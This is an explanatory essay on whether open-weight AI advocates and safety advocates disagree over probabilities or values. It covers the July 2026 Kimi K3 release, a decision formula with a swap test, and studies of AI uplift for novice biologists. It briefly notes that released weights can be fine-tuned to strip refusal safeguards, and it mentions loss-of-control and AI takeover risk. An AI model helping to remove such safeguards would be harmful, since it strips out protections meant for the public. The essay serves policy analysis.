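# Whether open-source and safety advocates disagree on probabilities or on values

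## Who disagrees about open-weight AI, and about what

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with large enough computers can run and modify the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, which answers their requests without releasing the weights. The leading American models are mostly closed. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

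Calling open-weight models "open source", as people often do, is imprecise because their weights can come with conditions that an open-source licence would not allow. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, lets anyone download its Kimi K3 model. But a large business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before hosting K3 for paying customers, as Willison explained in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

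Open-source proponents want developers to release their most capable models with open weights, though their reasons differ. Safety advocates, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from AI, tend to be warier of such releases, but many do not favour a ban.

### Why a release is permanent

The developer of a closed model can screen requests, suspend accounts, patch the model or switch it off. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic complied by shutting both down for everyone for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Such an order could not have worked on Moonshot's K3, because its weights are a 1.56-terabyte download and seven companies were already selling access to copies on the day Moonshot posted the weights.

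The developer's safeguards also do not reliably stay in place once the weights are released. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. CFG, a European think tank, told policymakers that this takes minimal effort and that thousands of variants with the safeguards removed already circulate. This is the main reason CFG gives for not applying arguments about open-source software directly to AI.

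How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much better someone can do a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that a model that made bioterrorists twice as effective might raise the casualties from an anthrax mailing from one to two, while one that made them a thousand times as effective would be far more serious.

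Marginal risk is the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already create. It can be small even when uplift is large, if an attacker could get the same help by tricking a closed model. The chipmaker Nvidia makes a point about marginal risk in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* when it says that misuse risks "are not unique to open systems". The point is incomplete, since a risk can exist in both kinds of system and still be much larger in one.

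A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's position. Two people can sign the same petition against releasing a model and have different cruxes. One expects the model to help somebody start a pandemic, and would change her mind if tests showed that it could not. The other thinks no company has the right to take an irreversible step on everyone's behalf, so the same tests would not change his mind.

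### July 2026

The dispute is years old, but the positions became unusually clear over two weeks in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the largest open-weight language model yet (Fortune, 2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings put it close behind the best American models, third on one general index and second on another. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as promised.

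Four days after the launch, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that parts of the administration wanted to keep American companies off Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. The White House had weighed an order that would let US firms host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who disliked regulation blocked those plans that year, but some of them had since left.

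The administration's public complaint was mostly about theft. Officials accused Moonshot of covertly training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation, while insisting that they supported open weights. Hacking was the danger people were discussing most, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers that same week judged K3 significantly less capable at it than other frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

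On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 first-day signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic still had not signed.

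Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a hospital build on an advanced model without training one, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that openness can improve safety, because closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to fund shared computing and datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions".

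Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published as *Our position on open-weights models*. His larger fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He argues that this danger does not depend on whether the models are open, and that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well make this second danger worse, because guardrails are hard to apply and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he opposes stopping legitimate American businesses from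 using Chinese models, as officials were reportedly considering, because those businesses are not the likely attackers and the measure would protect Anthropic from competition without addressing the threat.

Nobody in this exchange was defending a ban, and the US government had not imposed one by mid-October 2026. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had by then put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower tools such as procurement rules.

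### What each side grants the other

The signatories concede more than open-source proponents often do. They write that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because developers can't control the weights after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Nvidia also signed the letter, but three days later it called the risks "not unique to open systems", which is weaker than "distinct".

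Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He says Anthropic has never advocated banning them. He leaves undecided whether open models are riskier, and wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to find out. His stated disagreement with the letter is over its forecasts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

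The gap is narrow on paper but looks wider once one considers how little each side concedes. Amodei's praise covers models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", and Alexander observes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If so, the praise will soon not cover the most capable open-weight models. The signatories' admission also commits them to little, because they attach no restriction to it. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which means acting only after the harm, when the release can't be undone.

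Each side has answered the risk it finds easier to answer and left out a harder one. The signatories write about cyberattacks but never mention biology, although Amodei's leading example is a virus that spreads long before anyone can mass-produce a defence. Amodei writes about tyranny abroad but does not address the signatories' worry about a handful of companies at home, including his own, controlling advanced AI.

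### The range inside each camp

Open-source proponents would not agree on much else. Software developers are the core of the group. In June 2026 two of them, Nathan Lambert and Xu, wrote the Interconnects op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* because they feared that new AI rules would outlaw open models, by accident or design. They argue from the record of open-source software, which let students learn and small firms challenge large ones. They also describe open models as the only counterweight to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, but accept that the security risks are "worth monitoring". A month later, in the gloomier *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Lambert wrote that earlier waves of hostility had passed, but this time the government was already acting against closed models and could use the same tools against open ones.

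Civil libertarians argue from free speech and democracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) fought US export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that code is speech under the First Amendment. In June 2026 it applied the same reasoning to AI, though in defence of access to Anthropic's closed models. EFF also accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules. An article carried by the ACLU of Oklahoma argues that open models are good for freedom and democracy.

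Others argue from national advantage. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, the venture capitalists Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) expect that whoever supplies the models developers build on will supply the world's AI infrastructure. Hedlin extends the point to safety, arguing that since people will use open models whoever makes them, America should make safer ones than China's.

These reasons depend on different facts. If closed models became cheap and a dozen firms sold them, the developers' case would be much weaker, but the free-speech case would not change.

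The safety camp is just as mixed, and quieter on this subject than its opponents suppose. Alexander, who belongs to that camp and is neutral himself, says most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would rather wait for events to show this and save political effort for the threat of AI takeover, where waiting for a first disaster would be too late. He also sees the appeal of open weights, which he writes might make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs".

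People further along would accept most releases and restrict only models above some threshold of danger. Amodei's proposal could have that effect, depending on what happens to a model that fails its tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also seeks a middle path, and criticizes people for often treating openness "as a goal in itself" before anyone has shown how to do it safely.

Others would stop frontier development altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-standing research group on the dangers of superintelligence, drafts a treaty that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict some research. Its rules would cover any computing cluster above the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that threshold is high enough to leave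 most household use alone. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI also calls for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Such a halt would bind OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Moonshot. Alexander says backers of these plans treat any incompatibility with open weights as collateral damage.

The camps also overlap. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter for open weights.

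Governments don't fit neatly into either the open-source or the safety camp. American officials who object to K3 because it is Chinese, or because they think Moonshot stole it, are not objecting to openness itself. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

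### Who has money at stake

Nearly every company in the argument has a financial stake in it. Nvidia sells chips, and each additional capable model creates demand for them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that nobody else has, and a free rival of similar quality reduces what they can charge. Both are preparing to go public, and Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026. Firms such as Replit, which build products on other companies' models, want those models to be cheap. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, a company's revenue can help predict its position.

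Each side has used this against the other. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition, and an unnamed source told Axios that those labs or their allies bring up an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Anthropic has denied this. On the other side, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser asked when Nvidia would open up CUDA, the software that ties developers to its chips. 钟 reported the exchange in *一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (2026).

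But revenue predicts positions on open weights less well than it seems to. OpenAI and Google offer mostly closed models and signed anyway. OpenAI did so within days of its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warning that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", a remark quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. That is plausible, but it is easy to find a commercial motive for whatever a company says, so the motive is weak evidence about whether the company is right. EFF and MIRI also disagree widely, though neither sells chips or models.

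The two sides would disagree even if neither had money at stake. They plainly differ in their forecasts of how much an open model would add to the chance of an engineered pandemic, and of how likely the few who control closed models are to abuse that position. Neither Amodei nor the signatories put a number on either. The two sides may also differ about what they are willing to risk, and for the sake of what. If so, they could disagree even with the same forecasts.

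## How probabilities and values combine in a decision to release

Suppose a developer has trained a very capable model and must choose between releasing its weights and keeping it closed. Someone who judges by expected consequences, giving each possible outcome weight in proportion to its probability, favours release when

B + V + Δq·A > Δp·L

The symbol Δ means "change in". The terms are:

- B is the ordinary benefit of release, such as cheaper products and easier research.
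- V is the value this person places on openness for its own sake, whatever it leads to.
- Δq is how much release lowers the probability that the people who control advanced AI abuse their power. A is how bad that abuse would be.
- Δp is how much release raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. L is how bad the catastrophe would be.

Δp and Δq are forecasts, while V, A and L are value judgments. B combines the two, because it depends on a forecast of how many startups an open model will help and a value judgment about how important it is to help them.

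*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four benefits of open weights: outside scrutiny of models, easier AI research, wider adoption and innovation, and a spread of benefits and power beyond a few countries and labs. Nearly all of this belongs in B, except the spread of power, which belongs in Δq·A. None of it clearly belongs in V, because each item is a result of openness.

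The right-hand side is the marginal risk of release, measured against the same model kept closed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how to calculate a similar quantity for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer provides the model. The factor is 1 for a public service and can be higher for open weights, which lack a service's controls. If it were 3 for open weights, release would add twice the harm that the public service already causes. Anterola and colleagues chose their inputs for illustration, and they found the evidence on biological attacks too limited to support an estimate. They also say that the calculation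 does not determine release decisions, and it cannot, because it has no term for the benefits of release.

Both forecasts depend on what other developers do. If a rival is about to release an equally capable model, keeping this one closed makes little difference, so Δp and Δq are both close to zero. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, list this among the reasons people doubt that restriction works, but add that even a delay could help if defenders used the time. Δq also might not be positive. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expects open weights to increase competition among firms that build applications, but is less certain that they will do so among the firms that develop the models, whose power worries open-source proponents.

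The formula leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and people can no longer stop it. This is a large omission for safety advocates who fear loss of control more than misuse. It is also unclear which side of the formula the extra term belongs on. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that widely available models currently help independent researchers with few resources study alignment, and treats it as uncertain whether releasing powerful models would raise or lower the overall risk of an AI takeover.

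### The break-even probability

Dividing both sides by L gives the added probability of catastrophe at which this person is indifferent between release and restriction:

break-even probability = (B + V + Δq·A) / L

She favours release if she thinks Δp is below this threshold, and restriction if she thinks it is above. The threshold depends partly on her values, so two people can agree on Δp and still disagree about release without either making a mistake.

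Research on medical decisions uses a version of the same idea. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic model that finds the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not. If treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, it is worth giving when the chance of disease is above 10%. Doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. The paper adds a number for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Doubling that number doubles the threshold. For open weights, restriction is the treatment, catastrophe is the disease, and the side effects are lost benefits, lost openness and a greater danger of abused power. The comparison is loose, because doctors can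 draw on clinical trials, which have no equivalent for catastrophes.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is supposed to prevent. A similar mistake is easy to make in a decision to release. Someone who values openness because it keeps companies and governments honest has already counted that benefit in Δq·A and should not count it again in V.

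Analysts of terrorism use break-even probabilities because they can rarely estimate the threat itself. According to IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis*, they calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a security policy is worth its cost. Decision makers then only have to judge whether the actual probability is higher. The same method works for decisions about releasing open weights. A person whose break-even probability is 0.3% doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 5%, because both are above it. She does need better evidence if her estimates run from 0.1% to 1%, since the true figure could then be on either side of 0.3%.

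One can also solve for V, the value of openness in itself. Release is right if V is greater than Δp·L − B − Δq·A. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends this kind of calculation in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) for benefits that nobody can price. His opening example is a 2014 American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The government expected the cameras to cost $546 million to $620 million and could value the benefits at only $265 million to $396 million. It adopted the rule anyway, citing among other things the anguish of parents who run over their own children. Sunstein would have wanted officials to say how much the unpriced benefits had to be worth to close the gap, and to look for comparable cases or upper and lower bounds. He concedes that without such comparisons or bounds, critics may see the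 exercise as little more than a hunch.

### A worked example and the swap test

Let B, the ordinary benefit of the release, be 1 unit, and let L and A both be 1,000 units. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

A safety advocate thinks release would raise the probability of a misuse catastrophe by 1 percentage point and lower the probability of abused power by 0.2 points. She places no value on openness for its own sake (V = 0). For her, release gains 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 and has an expected loss of 10, so she favours restriction. An open-source proponent thinks release would raise the probability of catastrophe by only 0.1 points and lower the probability of abused power by a full point. He sets V at 5. For him, release gains 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 and has an expected loss of 1, so he favours release. The gains would equal the expected loss if release raised the probability of catastrophe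 by 0.3 points on her figures, or by 1.6 points on his.

The open-source advocate and the safety advocate differ in both probabilities and values, so it isn't obvious which difference makes them disagree about release. One way to find out is the swap test, in which each person keeps their own values but uses the other's probabilities, to see whether their verdict changes.

| Whose values | Whose probabilities | Gain from release | Expected loss | Verdict |
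|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate (V = 0) | Her own | 3 | 10 | Restrict |
| Advocate (V = 0) | The proponent's | 11 | 1 | Release |
| Proponent (V = 5) | His own | 16 | 1 | Release |
| Proponent (V = 5) | The advocate's | 8 | 10 | Restrict |
| Proponent (V = 12) | His own | 23 | 1 | Release |
| Proponent (V = 12) | The advocate's | 15 | 10 | Release |

With V at 5, both people change their verdicts, so their dispute is about probabilities. The proponent's verdict depends on them even though he values openness for its own sake and gives it five times the weight of all the ordinary benefits. He might well mistakenly describe the dispute as one of principle.

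When V is 12, only the advocate would change her decision if each accepted the other's forecasts. She would favour release, and the proponent would still favour it because their difference over V is enough to keep him from adopting her original position. The dispute is therefore about probabilities for her and about values for him. The turning point is V = 7, where he would be indifferent if he accepted her forecasts. Evidence could end the dispute by showing that his forecasts were right, but not by showing that hers were.

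His forecasts also matter, because if he kept them and gave up V entirely, he would compare a gain of 11 with a loss of 1 and still favour release. Either his forecasts or his values alone would be enough for him to favour release, so someone who hopes to change his mind has to change both.

Adopting the other side's forecasts may not change the advocate's decision either. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe would be twelve times worse than assumed so far, perhaps because she counts the future generations who would never be born, so L is 12,000. Even with the proponent's forecasts, her expected loss is 12 against a gain of 11, and she still favours restriction.

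If the original proponent, with V at 5, changed only his estimate of Δp, to 1%, he would still favour release, because the gain of 16 exceeds the loss of 10. He would change his verdict only if he also came to believe that release does little to prevent abuses of power. The advocate would change hers if she lowered her estimate of Δp to 0.1% or, barely, if she raised her estimate of Δq to 1%. A laboratory study of what a model adds to a bioterrorist's abilities could therefore decide the question for her without changing his mind, although with these numbers both verdicts depend on probabilities.

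### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

The swap test is based on a distinction that the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson drew in *Facts and Values* (1963). Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, as when doctors disagree about the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something and the other opposes it or favours it less, so that they can't both get what they want, as when two friends want to eat together but at different restaurants.

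Stevenson thought that moral arguments usually involve both kinds of disagreement. In his main example, a union says that a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company disagrees. They may disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. But the argument would end if the company came to support higher wages, even if they still disagreed about the cost of living. It would continue if they agreed on every fact and the company still refused.

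The advocate and the proponent likewise disagree in attitude about the release and in belief about Δp and Δq. They may also disagree in attitude about V, A and L. Stevenson observed that attitudes often follow beliefs, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal after learning that it burns. So agreement in belief may bring agreement in attitude, but it may not if people differ in temperament or upbringing. Stevenson thought that people usually can't tell at the start of an argument which will happen. He saw no evidence that facts will settle everything, but he thought it useful to assume they will, because the assumption keeps people looking for the facts.

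He also held that attitudes determine which beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant. A proponent with V at 12 could say the same about a study that confirmed all the advocate's forecasts. The proponent would accept the evidence but not think it decides the question, though the advocate might think he was refusing to face it.

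What people call values can turn out to be beliefs. In 2019, after OpenAI had held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse and prominent researchers had objected, Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that this was usually the case among AI researchers. They allowed that someone who treats openness as a fundamental value might reject any restriction on principle. In most cases, though, they expected the priority people give to openness or prudence to come from beliefs about the risks, about whether restriction works, and about how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, many proponents who first set V at 12 will, when pressed to explain why openness matters so much, move most of that 12 into B and Δq·A, which evidence can inform.

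### Why choices alone may not show which it is

All this assumes that people will say what they believe and what they value, but an observer often knows only their verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* recounts Stevenson's example of a chess expert who opens with a weak move against a novice. An onlooker can't tell from the move alone whether the expert believes it is strong or knows it is weak and wants to be kind.

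Economists often infer how likely someone thinks an event is from the bets that person will accept. The inference is reliable only if money is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. When its worth depends on what happens, economists call this state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert on a foreign election who believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she would not care about any money she won by betting on it. Anyone who inferred her forecast from her bets would get it wrong.

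In another, subtler case of Baccelli's, a surgeon named Smith thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so a dollar will be worth half as much to him. An observer who ignores this will conclude from his bets that he gives her a two-in-three chance of surviving. Bets on a global catastrophe have the same defect in a severe form, since there might be nothing to spend the winnings on. A person who turns down such a bet may think the catastrophe very unlikely or almost certain.

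The economist Drèze points out that probabilities and the scales of state-dependent utilities are multiplied together in expected utility, so observed decisions do not identify them separately. The expected loss from a release, Δp·L, is also a product. Two supporters of a release might both expect it to gain 3 units. One puts Δp at 0.1% and L at 1,000, while the other puts Δp at 1% and L at 100, perhaps because he cares less about people far away. Both calculate an expected loss of 1, so both favour release. Anyone who saw only their signatures on an open letter would assume they also agreed on Δp and L. If a study then persuaded both that Δp is 2%, the first would calculate an expected loss of 20 and favour restriction, while the second would calculate a loss of 2 and still favour release.

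As this example suggests, new information can help separate probabilities from values. Drèze shows how it can do this when combined with actions that change the probabilities. He gives the example of a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores and hears that a storm is forming. The sailor's bets on the voyage do not separate how likely he thinks he is to lose his mast from how much he would mind. But he could take on extra crew, which would make losing the mast less likely, or wait for the next day's forecast. Comparing his preferences across these options can reveal both. Drèze concedes that complete separation requires strict conditions, which many situations, perhaps most, will not meet.

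Another method is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with her preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities, and derives her beliefs and utilities together. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) shows that this method does not guarantee a unique answer, because the answer depends on which hypothetical probabilities are chosen, and that choice is arbitrary. The paper develops an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler that does guarantee a unique answer.

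The swap test is informally related to these methods and has some of their weaknesses. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, and critics doubt what such preferences mean. The worst difficulty comes from asking people to compare an option they would face under one set of beliefs with an option they would face under another, a choice nobody ever makes. The swap test avoids this because it asks only what someone would choose if she held one set of beliefs. But it also reveals less, since it can show that a person's values are enough to support her verdict without showing how heavily she weighs a catastrophe.

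Asking people to suppose a value for Δp also relies on them to take the supposition seriously. A proponent who hears "suppose Δp is 1%" may still think it is 0.1% and answer accordingly. Economists prefer bets to statements partly because a bet shows which beliefs a person is ready to act on, and nobody has to act on a hypothetical answer. The evidence would be stronger if a person said that a higher Δp would change her verdict and then changed it when a credible estimate came in higher.

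### When a value has no price

The formula applies to one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that many small marginal risks can add up to a large one, and says that companies or regulators must therefore first decide how much risk is tolerable. Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 0.2% to the probability of catastrophe. Each release falls below the advocate's break-even probability of 0.3%, but together they add about 2%. That would be acceptable to her if each also brought the full gain of 3, but the tenth open model probably brings much less than the first. She could account for this by lowering the gain for each successive release. But the formula doesn't allow for a fixed ceiling on total risk, because any risk is acceptable under it if the gain is large enough.

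A ceiling is one kind of constraint, a rule that excludes some options before anyone weighs harms and benefits. Both sides of this dispute include people who think in constraints, and adopting each other's probabilities would not change their positions. Some believe that publishing a model is free speech and that no estimate of Δp entitles a government to forbid it. Others believe that no company may expose everyone to an added risk of catastrophe without their consent, however small the risk.

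Giving V a very large value does not fully represent a right, because a large enough Δp can still outweigh it. With the advocate's forecast of Δq, a proponent who set V at 500 would favour restriction once Δp passed about 50%. Making V infinite does not help much, because if someone else makes L infinite, the formula compares two infinities and gives no answer.

A right to publish concerns what a government may forbid, so it may not address whether releasing a model is a good idea, which is what the formula is meant to assess. Someone can consistently think that a release would be reckless and that the state has no right to stop it. The swap test should treat these questions separately, because better forecasts might change this person's advice to the developer without changing their view of the law.

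Sunstein accepts part of the objection to pricing. He agrees that human goods differ in kind, and he notes that many people seem to reject trade-offs over what psychologists call sacred values. He gives the example of people in wheelchairs who would pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. Charging them for that access would make little sense, he writes, because the law was not meant to give rights only to people willing to buy them. He still defends quantification on practical grounds. A government that protects a right will spend only a certain amount on it, and it does better to know that amount. By the same reasoning, a country that permits open weights accepts some Δp, whether or not anyone has worked it out. A defender of the right can fairly reply that tolerating a risk is different from naming the risk at which one would give up the right, but he should be ready to say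 what he would do if Δp were 50%.

Raising the stakes in this way is a reasonable test of whether someone holds a constraint or just a strong preference. The EFF's openness to limited rules on cybersecurity suggests that its commitment to free speech is a very strong preference rather than a constraint. On the safety side, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) asks for "rigorous cost-benefit analysis" of weight releases in place of an ideological commitment to openness. It calls releasing models that can create weapons of mass destruction irresponsible, and mentions no benefit that might outweigh the danger. That conclusion could come from a cost-benefit analysis in which L is enormous, or from a constraint that no benefit can override. Both would rule out releasing a model that clearly has such abilities, but they lead to different decisions about a model that has a 1% chance of having them.

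## How much catastrophic risk open release adds

Releasing a model's weights adds to the chance of an engineered pandemic only if several conditions all hold. The model has to provide information that an attacker lacks. The attacker has to use it to make a working pathogen, which takes equipment and skill. He has to want to kill people indiscriminately, and the pathogen has to spread. He also has to have been unable to get the same help from a search engine, a closed model or an older open one.

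*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, recommended studying this whole chain, not just the knowledge models contain. Researchers have since learned a fair amount about how much models help in a laboratory. They know much less about who would attempt an attack, and very little about how much of the risk comes from open weights.

### What a model knows and what a novice can do with it

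Frontier models can help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with two groups in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer computing task each, with or without models. Overall, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

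The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices evidently didn't get as much out of the models as they could have.

Models of the same generation helped people far less in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly gave 76 of them only the internet and the other 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and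 OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use the models. Their tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Only nine people succeeded in total, so two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

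The partial results lean towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

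Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, the people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while the people with models became less convinced that they had helped. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that forecasters had also expected the models to help more than they did.

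The weak result has two main explanations. One is that people lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from hands-on work and that no text can fully convey. If so, better chatbots may not help much. The other is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, in which case better ones would help.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a good deal of bad advice when they and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, suggesting that poor manual skill was the problem. However, many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials,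 then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among people who had done so was 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count.

The 41% may overstate how well everyone else would have done, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the others would have failed anyway. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that tacit knowledge alone explains the result. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

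*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four co-authors, 2026), a companion piece from SecureBio, claims more than the evidence supports. It argues that people wrongly lump together basic laboratory skills, which a beginner can learn in weeks, and expert judgment, which takes years. The simplest kinds of misuse, it argues, require only the basic skills. As evidence that these are easy to learn, it cites the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biology. The distinction is useful, but students usually have teachers and teammates. In the Active Site trial, 153 people worked without either for eight weeks, and nine completed the core tasks. An attacker might keep trying for longer.

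Few later trials have put people in a laboratory. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small test comparing Beam with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model Reflection assigned them. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because the small sample and significant outlier that Reflection mentions make the result unclear. Every participant used one of the two models, so the test also could not show how either compares with the internet. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

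Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. It also reports that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, though this doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the guidance.

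The user's own skill at laboratory work may matter less over time. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow OpenAI's model could carry out by itself, in simulation and on harmless organisms. If automated laboratories become easy to hire, an attacker could pay to avoid the obstacle that the Active Site trial measured.

### Who would try, and whether an attack would spread

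Even if models turned large numbers of novices into competent virologists, the danger would depend on how many of them wanted to start an epidemic.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) quantified this for "lone wolves", his term for individuals and very small groups. He estimated how many people have various levels of training, what share could make a virus, what share of those would be caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

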